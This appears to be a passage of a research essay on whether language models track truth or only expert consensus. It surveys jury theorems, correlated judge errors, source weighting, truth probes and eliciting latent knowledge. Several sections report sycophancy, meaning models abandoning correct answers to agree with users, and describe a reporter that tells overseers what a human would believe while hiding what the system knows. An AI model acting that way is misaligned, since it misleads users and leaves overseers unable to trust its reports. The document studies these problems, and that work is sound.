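Suppose experts accept 90% of the true claims in some field and 30% of the false ones, and a model asserts 95% of the claims they accept and 5% of those they reject. The model then asserts 86% of the true claims and 32% of the false ones. The difference, 0.54, is the product of the difference between the model's two rates (0.9) and the difference between the experts' (0.6). The model therefore tracks the truth, but less well than the experts do. If experts accept true and false claims equally often, the product is zero however closely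 the model follows them. The model can do better only if the corpus contains evidence of the truth besides the consensus, such as Eijkman's report on his chickens, and the model uses it.

A model that follows consensus also lags behind it. Reynolds, who uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, points out that a text-trained model can inherit the results of past corrections, because people checked and revised much of what they wrote. After training ends, however, new facts can't affect the model's answers until it is retrained. With regular retraining, the total delay is the time writers take to notice a change plus the time until the next training run.

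Old text can add to this delay. Suppose the amount written on a subject doubles every 15 years, and from some date every new author accepts a discovery. Fifteen years later, half of everything written will still be from before that date, so a model that only counted documents would take that long to switch. Developers can shorten the delay by favouring recent documents, and a model that takes account of when a text was written can give a book from 1850 less weight than one from 1930.

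Retrieval lets a model use new information before its next training run, but only after writers have noticed the change. By contrast, a tool that runs a program and returns the error gives a result that depends on the program itself, not on anyone's opinion of it. Reynolds predicts that each such addition will help mainly with tasks that lacked that kind of check, and that training on human preferences will improve conversation before it improves accuracy. The paper reports no experiments, so others would have to test these predictions.

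### People also rely on testimony

A belief learned from other people's reports can track the truth if the chain of reports behind it is sound. For example, a textbook might support the claim that the earth circles the sun by citing parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position as the earth moves. In a sound chain, the astronomer would not have reported the shift if there had been none, and the textbook's author would not have included it without the astronomer's report. Almost no one who believes that the earth circles the sun has measured this shift, and people know their own dates of birth only from others. If learning from reports ruled out tracking the truth, people would know very little. So the fact that a model learns about the world only through its corpus does not by itself distinguish it from people.

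Philosophers disagree about why we are entitled to believe what we are told. David Hume held in 1748 that we trust testimony because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that trust has to come first, since children believe adults long before they can check what adults say, and that trust is reasonable until we have grounds for doubt. On Reid's view, a model trained on text starts out much like a child. Hume's view gives less support for the model's reliance on testimony, because the model has only compared reports with other reports, never with facts.

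Some of those other reports do describe checks, though, such as Gassendi's report that Mercury crossed the sun when Kepler had predicted. A person who doubts a report can also question the witness, which a model without tools cannot do.

It also matters how the experts came to agree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that when experts disagree, an additional believer gives a layperson more evidence for a claim only if that person would have been less likely to believe it had it been false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru teaches adds no evidence. Boaz Miller proposed in 2013 that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when the experts mean the same things by their terms and standards, several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the experts come from varied social backgrounds. A corpus often contains clues about these conditions in citations, methods sections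 and prefaces, but simply counting assertions ignores them.

### When agreement is evidence

The mathematical case for counting heads comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that each of *n* judges answers a two-way question correctly with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and that whether one judge is right is independent of whether the others are. For odd *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

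$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This rises towards 1 as *n* grows. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that judges who don't influence each other, as in a secret ballot, are not necessarily independent. They may have heard the same lying witness, or learned the same mistaken theory at university. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 80% of cases, and each judge is then right 70% of the time. In the other 20% it is misleading, and each judge is right 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the majority of 101 such judges will almost always be right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it is misleading, so it will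 be right about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if the judges were independent. Adding more judges would not help.

Corpora have this problem in an extreme form, because authors copy from each other. Fifty encyclopedia entries that all derive from one monograph are one witness and not fifty. Models trained on much the same text then become poor witnesses for one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by asking models which of two answers to a prompt was better and comparing their verdicts with trusted labels. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

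$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain and colleagues' ten judges (five small open models, each with two styles of prompt) had an average correlation of 0.21, so the average of their votes varies as much as that of about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation would never raise this effective number above 1/0.21, or about five. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number does not predict how often the majority is right. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Agreement among three leading models is therefore much weaker confirmation than it appears.

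Results are mixed on whether polling models improves accuracy. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions to five open models and pooled 125 answers to each question. No way of combining the votes consistently beat a single answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning benchmarks, agreement between different models was the best way to pick the right solution out of twelve candidates, short of looking up the answer. The paper attributes this to the models making different mistakes.

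Part of the conflict may come from the kind of question being asked. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same wrong answer, and most disputed claims about the world are of this kind. A hard mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so two models that agree on one answer are more likely to be right. Figures from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues partly support this. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most common wrong answer made up 20–63% of wrong responses. On an easier set of problems it made up 65–87%, even though wrong answers should have been able to vary at least as much there.

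### How testimony can reveal a truth that most witnesses get wrong

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) showed in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that the truth can be recovered from people's testimony even when most of them are wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. They also asked everyone to predict how others would answer. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. According to a RetailWire report of an interview with McCoy, a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, while the predicted share was only 23%. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that more people give than was predicted, which in this case was "no".

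Comparing two possible worlds shows why this works. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people will say yes. If it is not, 60% will, because some of them know that the capital is Harrisburg. People know both percentages but are not certain which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. In the actual world 60% say yes, which is below the average prediction, so the method selects "no".

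The votes alone could not reveal this, even if everyone also stated how confident they were. Prelec and colleagues prove it by constructing two questions that ideal reasoners would answer with identical votes and identical confidence, though the correct answers are opposite:

| | Philadelphia, capital of Pennsylvania? | Columbia, capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
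| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only people's predictions of what others will say distinguish the two cases. A language model's training corpus contains such predictions as well as votes. Someone who writes "many people think the capital is Philadelphia, but it is Harrisburg" gives both the answer and a prediction of what others will say. A model that only counted assertions would lose that information, but training on such text doesn't require a model to work that way.

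The guarantee holds only if people answer honestly and know roughly how the votes would divide in each possible world. Some of them must also have evidence that the others lack, so that the correct answer gets more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. The method cannot supply evidence that nobody has, such as stellar parallax in 1633.

In tests with real people, the method made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on state capitals and about 21% fewer across 490 questions of several kinds. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was expensive, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge again for each person.

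Attempts to apply the idea to models have had mixed results. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applied a related measure to the answers of single models and found gains of up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 code review items, the surprisingly popular answer was about one point less accurate than the majority's. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that on yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the surprisingly *unpopular* answer was right 80% of the time. (The sample was small, and the exam's makers had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong.)

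A plausible explanation is that people have often identified common misconceptions as such in writing, so the corpus includes text by an informed minority who expected most people to disagree with them. There may be no such minority on obscure expert questions, or among several models trained on the same text.

The same principle can serve as a training signal. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sampled groups of answers from one model and rewarded those that were more common than the group had predicted, without giving it the correct answers. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the theory behind the reward concerns the model's own belief rather than the facts, so a model that had absorbed a mistaken consensus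 could earn the reward by sticking to it when a better-informed user objected.

### Measuring the accuracy of departures

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model tracks truth or consensus. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which the consensus is right 950 times. A model that always follows the consensus scores 95%. A second model corrects 40 of the 50 consensus errors but makes 20 errors where the consensus is right, so it scores 97%. The scores differ by only two points, even though the first model never contradicts the consensus and the second does so 60 times. We need to measure how often a model is right when it contradicts the consensus, which for the second model is 40 times out of 60, or 67%.

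A report of the accuracy of departures should also give the share of the consensus's errors that the model corrects, here 40 out of 50. A more cautious model might depart from the consensus only 30 times and be right in 25 of those cases. It would also score 97%, and its departures would be more accurate (83%), but it would leave half of the errors in place. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed correction does compared with a false one.

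Two baselines, 5% and 50%, help in judging the 67%. A model that departed from the consensus on 60 questions at random would be right on about three of them, or 5%, because the consensus is wrong on only 5% of the questions. A rate clearly above 5% shows that the departures depend on the truth to some extent. But to beat the consensus overall, a model must be right in more than half of its departures. A model that was right in 20 of 60 would pick out errors far better than chance but still score 93%, worse than the pure follower.

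Such tests have to be large because a model rarely departs from the consensus. In this example, 60 departures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 77% for the model's accuracy when it departs. Adding questions that everyone gets right narrows the interval very little, so a good test needs many questions on which the consensus is wrong. It also needs an answer key that does not come from the consensus.

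## Whether learning from text means repeating the majority

A language model predicts each passage from the words that come before it, and those words often reveal what kind of author is writing. This counts against the argument's first premise, that a model learns to assert things about as often as its corpus does.

### A corpus of 1,000 passages

Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 passages on astronomy. In 950 of them the author concludes that the sun circles the earth, and in 50 that the earth circles the sun. Take all the passages that open in the same way, and let $n_{\text{geo}}$ and $n_{\text{helio}}$ be the numbers that reach each conclusion. If the model gives the geocentric conclusion a probability of *q* after that opening, its loss on these passages is

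$$-\,n_{\text{geo}}\log q\;-\;n_{\text{helio}}\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q=n_{\text{geo}}/(n_{\text{geo}}+n_{\text{helio}})$. If the opening gives no hint about the author, *q* is 0.95.

Now suppose that 40 of the 50 heliocentric authors mention the phases of Venus before their conclusion, and that only 10 of the 950 geocentric authors do. Of the 50 passages that mention the phases, 40 are heliocentric, so the best prediction after such an opening gives a moving earth a probability of 80%. The same corpus therefore supports odds of 19 to 1 against a moving earth or 4 to 1 in favour, depending on the prompt.

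Training favors learning this difference, because a model that ignored Venus would have an average loss of 0.199 per passage, while one that took account of it would have 0.081. So a model can fit its corpus perfectly and still give the minority's answer in contexts typical of the minority. But the calculation would be the same if the 50 authors were cranks and the opening was one of their slogans. It shows that the minority view survives training, but not whether the model can tell a true minority view from a false one.

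A base model may continue a bare question as a quiz or a school catechism. Post-training makes a patient, well-organised explanation much more likely. Such explanations come mostly from textbooks and encyclopedias, so an assistant's default answers are probably closer to reference works than to the corpus as a whole. That helps when the reference works are right, but they can be wrong together, as in 1633, when most of them taught Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy.

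### When mistakes cancel

The software that picks each token usually adjusts the model's probabilities first. It raises each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the 5% chance of a heliocentric answer shrinks to about 0.3%. When τ is near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the authors it learned from.

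Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that this vote can outperform every individual voter. They trained small models on the moves of chess games from the website Lichess, without including the rules or the players' strength, and used only games by players up to a set rating for each model. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Under the assumptions of their proof, this gain is impossible at a temperature of 1, because the model then plays like an average of its sources, which cannot be better than the best of them.

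This happens because weak players blunder in different ways. If 40% of them find the best move in some position and the other 60% split among six different blunders, the best move wins the vote by a wide margin. If the 60% had all made the same blunder, that blunder would have won. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position and by more than 5 in some. Much of the benefit therefore came from a few critical positions.

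The method also stopped working as the players improved. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves varied less in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. They add that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot.

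In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested facts instead of chess. They invented a world of people and places and simulated experts who each knew only part of it and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts, each of whom was right on about 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. This works because about 20 experts give the true answer to any question, while the other 80 give many different false ones. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the earth moves, the 80 would all give the same wrong answer, and the model would repeat it.

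Abreu and colleagues point out that people who are not experts often share their misconceptions, so votes on real questions will not always cancel mistakes. A model could still do well if people write more about what they understand. For two sources *a* and *b*, they show that the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well source *a* answers question *x*, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a passage about *x* comes from *a*. In words, whoever is better on a topic must tend to write more of the text about it. Medicine may often meet this condition. Astronomy in 1633 did so less well, because most of what people had written about the planets came from teachers who repeated Ptolemy and had never looked through a telescope.

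### Weighting some sources above others

A model that could recognise better-informed writers and give their claims more weight could learn from them even if they wrote less than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. The researchers replaced the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. Some training documents stated who an alias stood for, and each began with one of two random strings that served as source names. In the first stage of training, statements from one source always agreed with the other facts about that alias in the training data, and statements from the second source never did.

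In the second stage, the model saw only statements about new aliases, from both sources, with nothing to confirm or contradict them. It then answered questions about those aliases better when the statement had come from the previously reliable source. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it was stronger in larger models. The loss in the second stage did not directly reward this difference, because it treated both kinds of statement the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation. They were also puzzled that, on one type of question, statements from a source the model had never seen before led to even better answers than those from the reliable source.

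In another version, the good source was right 95% of the time instead of always. The model then absorbed the good source's occasional false statements more than the bad source's occasional true ones, even though the training data included facts that showed which statements were true. So source weighting can override evidence, much as deference to an authority does in people. Reliability here also means agreement with the rest of the corpus. A model trained on textbooks based on Ptolemy would rate Ptolemy an excellent source. It would rate Kepler higher only if it had learned from records of where the planets appeared. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could adopt a common misunderstanding because it seems consistent.

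Real sources are not labelled, but their style may serve as a label. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful authors write alike and that models learn to represent them as a group. They trained Alpaca, an early assistant, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions and tested it on unrelated ones. An automatic grader judged 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Learning that blood type does not determine personality cannot teach a model about climate, so the training must have changed something more general, such as which kind of author the model imitated.

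The gain was much smaller on a different collection of misconceptions. Human graders rated 54% of answers truthful before and 59% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in their main set of questions, so a model could learn to answer "no" without learning anything about truth.

Their experiment with invented arithmetic gives clearer evidence about what the mechanism requires. Each operator had a right and a wrong meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and simulated authors differed in which meaning they used. When some authors were right about nearly everything, the model inferred that another mostly truthful author would also be right about an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, the model gave wrong answers on behalf of the most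 truthful author, because the most similar author was wrong about the operator in question.

Kepler was right about planetary orbits but also cast horoscopes, which shows how this could go wrong in a real corpus. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in a field, so their results are evidence that a model can move from popular belief to expert belief. They expect no such generalisation in contexts where the training data contain no true statements.

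Later experiments suggest that models rank real kinds of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains conflicting claims, models accept the claim from the source with the better reputation, though their stated preferences often differ from their choices. The paper also proposes extra training so that repeating a claim in the prompt does not change which claim the model accepts. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes similar rankings of eight news outlets in models that read images as well as text. The rankings agree with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service, but the paper treats the service as one contested professional standard. People write about reputations too, so a model can learn a mistaken consensus about whom to believe, just as it can learn one about planets.

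### Conclusions that no document states

Premise 4 of the argument holds that a model's reasoning is reproduced text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can give a model a conclusion that appears nowhere in its training documents. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, such as one giving the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. Each unknown city was one of five well-known cities, and the cities used to locate it were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document named the unknown city or gave enough information by itself to identify it. After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could also often say what people there eat.

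The other tasks required different kinds of inference. A model must combine at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on single tosses, then asked them for probabilities. From the answers, they could tell which coin a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. When trained on pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write down the function connecting them, such as dividing by three and rounding down, but it did poorly when two unnamed functions generated the data together. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

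The inference seems to happen during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents directly into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and the coins. (They did not let it write out its reasoning, which might have helped.)

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea to explanations, with models using facts from earlier training to infer what explains the behaviour in later training data. The paper treats source weighting as a special case, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why its statements fit with everything else. On this account, models use the same ability to weigh sources and to draw conclusions from scattered evidence.

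This is good evidence against the strong form of premise 4, because the statement "City 50337 is Paris" did not appear in the training documents. It is weaker evidence about departures from consensus, because none of Treutlein and colleagues' documents contradicted the right answer. A closer parallel to Galileo would be a corpus in which 950 documents say that City 50337 is Rome and 50 give distances that only fit Paris. If a model trained on that corpus still answered Paris, its answer would follow the evidence rather than the more common statement. The model also only had to identify a city it had already learned much about, whereas a new scientific idea has to be invented before anyone can recognise it.

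### Whether compression favours truth or only consistency

Another reason to expect models to favour the truth comes from information theory. A token to which a model gives probability *p* needs about −log₂ *p* bits to record, so a model with a lower loss is also a better compressor of its corpus. The principle of minimum description length says to prefer the theory *M* that minimises

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

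where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory and *L*(*D* | *M*) the number needed to record the data *D* with its help. True claims about a subject tend to follow from a few rules, whereas unrelated mistakes need separate entries. If 5,000 wrong answers each take one of 12 forms at random, recording which form each one takes costs about 18,000 bits. One false rule that generates all 5,000 costs only as much as the rule.

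Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others every error of a given type followed the same false rule. Earlier work mostly asked whether the model found the right solution more probable than one particular wrong one. That comparison is misleading. A model that gave 50% to the right answer and divided the other 50% among 12 wrong ones would win every such contest without favouring the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore added up all the possible wrong answers:

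$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller ones did not exceed 50%. The older comparison had suggested a success rate of 87% for the same model. With a single false rule, scores were between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions happened to be slightly shorter. Larger models gave a similar pattern:

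| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer, 474 million parameters | Share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| From a table, using one visible digit of the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

Training thus filtered out some of the random errors but none of the coherent ones. When Krestnikov raised the proportion of coherent errors to three false solutions for every two correct ones, the model preferred the false version in 72% of pairs. When the errors were random, the model preferred correct answers at a higher rate than they appeared in the training data, even with four wrong solutions for every correct one.

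The results do not show that compression is the cause. If it were, the right answer's share should have risen when false rules had more constants to store, but it did not rise as the number of constants went from 1 to 64. Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper, including this one. How well the model can predict the error seems to matter more than how long the error takes to describe. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, did not fit the pattern. The right answer's share against it was 55.6%, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. The study has one author and covers mostly synthetic mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models.

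Ptolemy's astronomy was a coherent but false theory that astronomers accepted for centuries. A model could learn it once and then predict thousands of passages, and nothing in these experiments suggests that next-token training would penalise it for being false. As Krestnikov puts it, "models compress text, not reality". Kepler's theory would help a model compress the recorded positions of the planets if the corpus contained enough of them, but the model would still have to learn Ptolemy's theory to predict the 950 passages that follow him. Consistency favours the truth only where a false theory also has to agree with something outside it, such as observations or a neighbouring science.

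### Popular falsehoods and larger models

The best-known evidence that models repeat the majority comes from TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions on which Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca. According to Joshi and colleagues, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who published it in 2021, found that models mimic human falsehoods and that larger models were generally less truthful. Larger models do better on most tests, but here they apparently did worse because they fit the corpus more closely, including its popular mistakes.

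In 2022 Jason Wei, Yi Tay and Quoc Le reported that as models grew, truthfulness fell only up to a point and then rose again. *ConflictScore* (2026) gives a score of 85.03 on TruthfulQA for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model revised its answers with access to retrieved documents, so the score isn't comparable with Alpaca's 39%. Asking the model to first judge each document's trustworthiness raised the score only to 85.19.

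Scores may have improved partly because the test's questions and answers have been public since 2021 and could be in later training data. The test also sets popular belief against well-documented expert knowledge, so a model can do well by siding with the experts. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would recognize a truth that reference works don't yet support, as was the case with heliocentrism in 1633.

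### Training on human approval

Post-training can also pull a model toward what people already believe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model scores the answers, having been trained on human raters' choices between pairs of answers to predict which they will prefer. Raters can only reward what looks right to them, so a rater who shares a misconception will tend to mark down the answer that corrects it, and a rater who is unsure may prefer the answer that agrees with the user.

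Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it throughout models trained with RLHF. In an Anthropic preference dataset, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. People and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users so much that its answers became unreliable.

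*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a modest bias among raters can become a larger one in the model. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model $\pi_0$, and the ideal result is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the predicted approval of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, agreement earns one extra point of approval, and β is 0.5. The odds of agreement are multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 76% of the time. The paper proposes a correction to training that prevents agreement from increasing. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because comparing two answers cannot separate being right from being agreeable. That is a theoretical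 position, and the paper's evidence for it consists of earlier findings like Sharma's.

Newer measurements cast doubt on how much human approval is to blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests open models after each stage of training. The largest increase in sycophancy generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and the later training on preferences added little or nothing. Much of that increase was in social habits such as validating the user's feelings. The base models already had a high rate of giving up a correct answer when a user objected, which is the kind of sycophancy that matters most for truth. The toy corpus suggests a reason. A user's stated opinion is part of the context, and people who begin a passage with an opinion usually go on to agree with it. Comparisons with the base models need care, however, because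 some of their responses to another test were malformed.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure changes in a model's answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, does not separate how strongly a user's claim pushes the model from how confident the model was in its original answer. Suppose an objection divides the odds of the original answer by *e*. A model that was 60% sure drops to 36% and switches, while one that was 90% sure drops to 77% and keeps its answer, although the push was the same. According to the paper, post-training changes the model's initial confidence far more than the strength of the push.

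The same paper summarises a comparison of 17 models in which post-training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training reduced it. It also describes work in which a plain statement of the user's opinion was enough to trigger sycophancy, and a claim to expertise made almost no difference. A model that gives way in such a case yields about as readily to a novice as to someone who has reason to know, unlike Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, which treated its two sources differently.

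## Whether models represent truth or common belief internally

A model that abandons a correct answer when a user objects may still contain information that the answer was correct. It could also repeat a mistaken consensus while representing it internally as false. Researchers look for such differences with probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers inside a model as it reads a statement to estimate whether the statement is true.

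### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Information passes only forward through a sentence, so in "The earth is round" only the activations at "round" can depend on the whole statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that if the model judges the whole statement, the judgement should therefore show up near the end.

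To build a probe, a researcher runs several hundred statements with known labels through the model and records the activations at the end of each one, from one chosen layer. The simplest linear probe averages these activations separately for the true statements ($\mu^+$) and the false ones ($\mu^-$). The difference between the averages is a direction, and the probe scores a new statement by how far it lies along that direction:

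$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}x)$$

Here *x* is the new statement's activations minus the average over all the statements, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction is then (2, −1). A new statement at (2.5, 1) differs from the overall average by (0.5, −0.5), which gives a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82.

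The researcher then tests the probe on other topics, because a probe fitted to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" may only detect that Paris and France often occur together. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure in LLaMA 30b when they rebuilt an earlier kind of probe, which used a small neural network instead of a single direction. After training on other topics, the probe classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy below 50% suggests that it often classified a statement and its negation the same way. Adding negated statements about companies and the original scientific statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

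Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had more success with larger models and with probes fitted to statements together with their opposites. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes fitted only to comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. They also added a probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true, from 0 for no effect to 1 for as much confidence as it had in true statements. A direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the smaller model. Subtracting it from the activations on true statements, to make the model call them false, scored 0.97. So the model uses information along this direction when it judges a statement.

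Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction only marks likely wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. On some datasets where the likely wording is often false, probes fitted to likely and unlikely endings of non-factual text did worse than chance. Adding the likelihood direction still shifted the smaller model's true/false answers by 0.70, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. The probes fitted to true and false statements therefore detect more than likely wording. But the statements were all uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

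### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described this difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show. If a thief tampers with the camera and the system correctly predicts that the camera will still show the diamond, the prediction must depend on information about the tampering. The developers want that information, so they train an extra component, the reporter, on questions that people can answer with confidence.

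Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports in human terms what the system has inferred about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. If the diamond is stolen in a way nobody could detect on the video, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

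A perfect translator and a perfect simulator give identical answers throughout training, and so have the same loss, because the developers include only cases in which the person watching is right. But if 3 labels in 1,000 are wrong, the translator's answers differ from three of the labels and the simulator's from none, so training favours the simulator.

A physicist labelling statements for a probe in 1904 would have marked "The ether carries light" as true, so the direction that best fitted the labels would have represented what physicists believed. A linear probe is much simpler than the reporters in the vault example and could not work out by itself what people believe. But it could find common belief in the model if the model already represents it, which is likely, since knowing what writers believe helps to predict what they write.

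Other attempts to favour the translator have run into counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

### Searching for truth without labels

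If human labels are the problem, one solution is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, appends "Yes" and then "No" to each question and records the activations for both versions. It then looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ with the smallest total of

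$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the method from answering 0.5 to everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, the search was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which made one model, UnifiedQA, answer less accurately (70.9%, down from 80.4%). The search still found the right answer 83.8% of the time, so the model's activations contained better information than its answers. The researchers caution that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the answers, so the model may have been confused by the unusual prompt rather than misled by its content.

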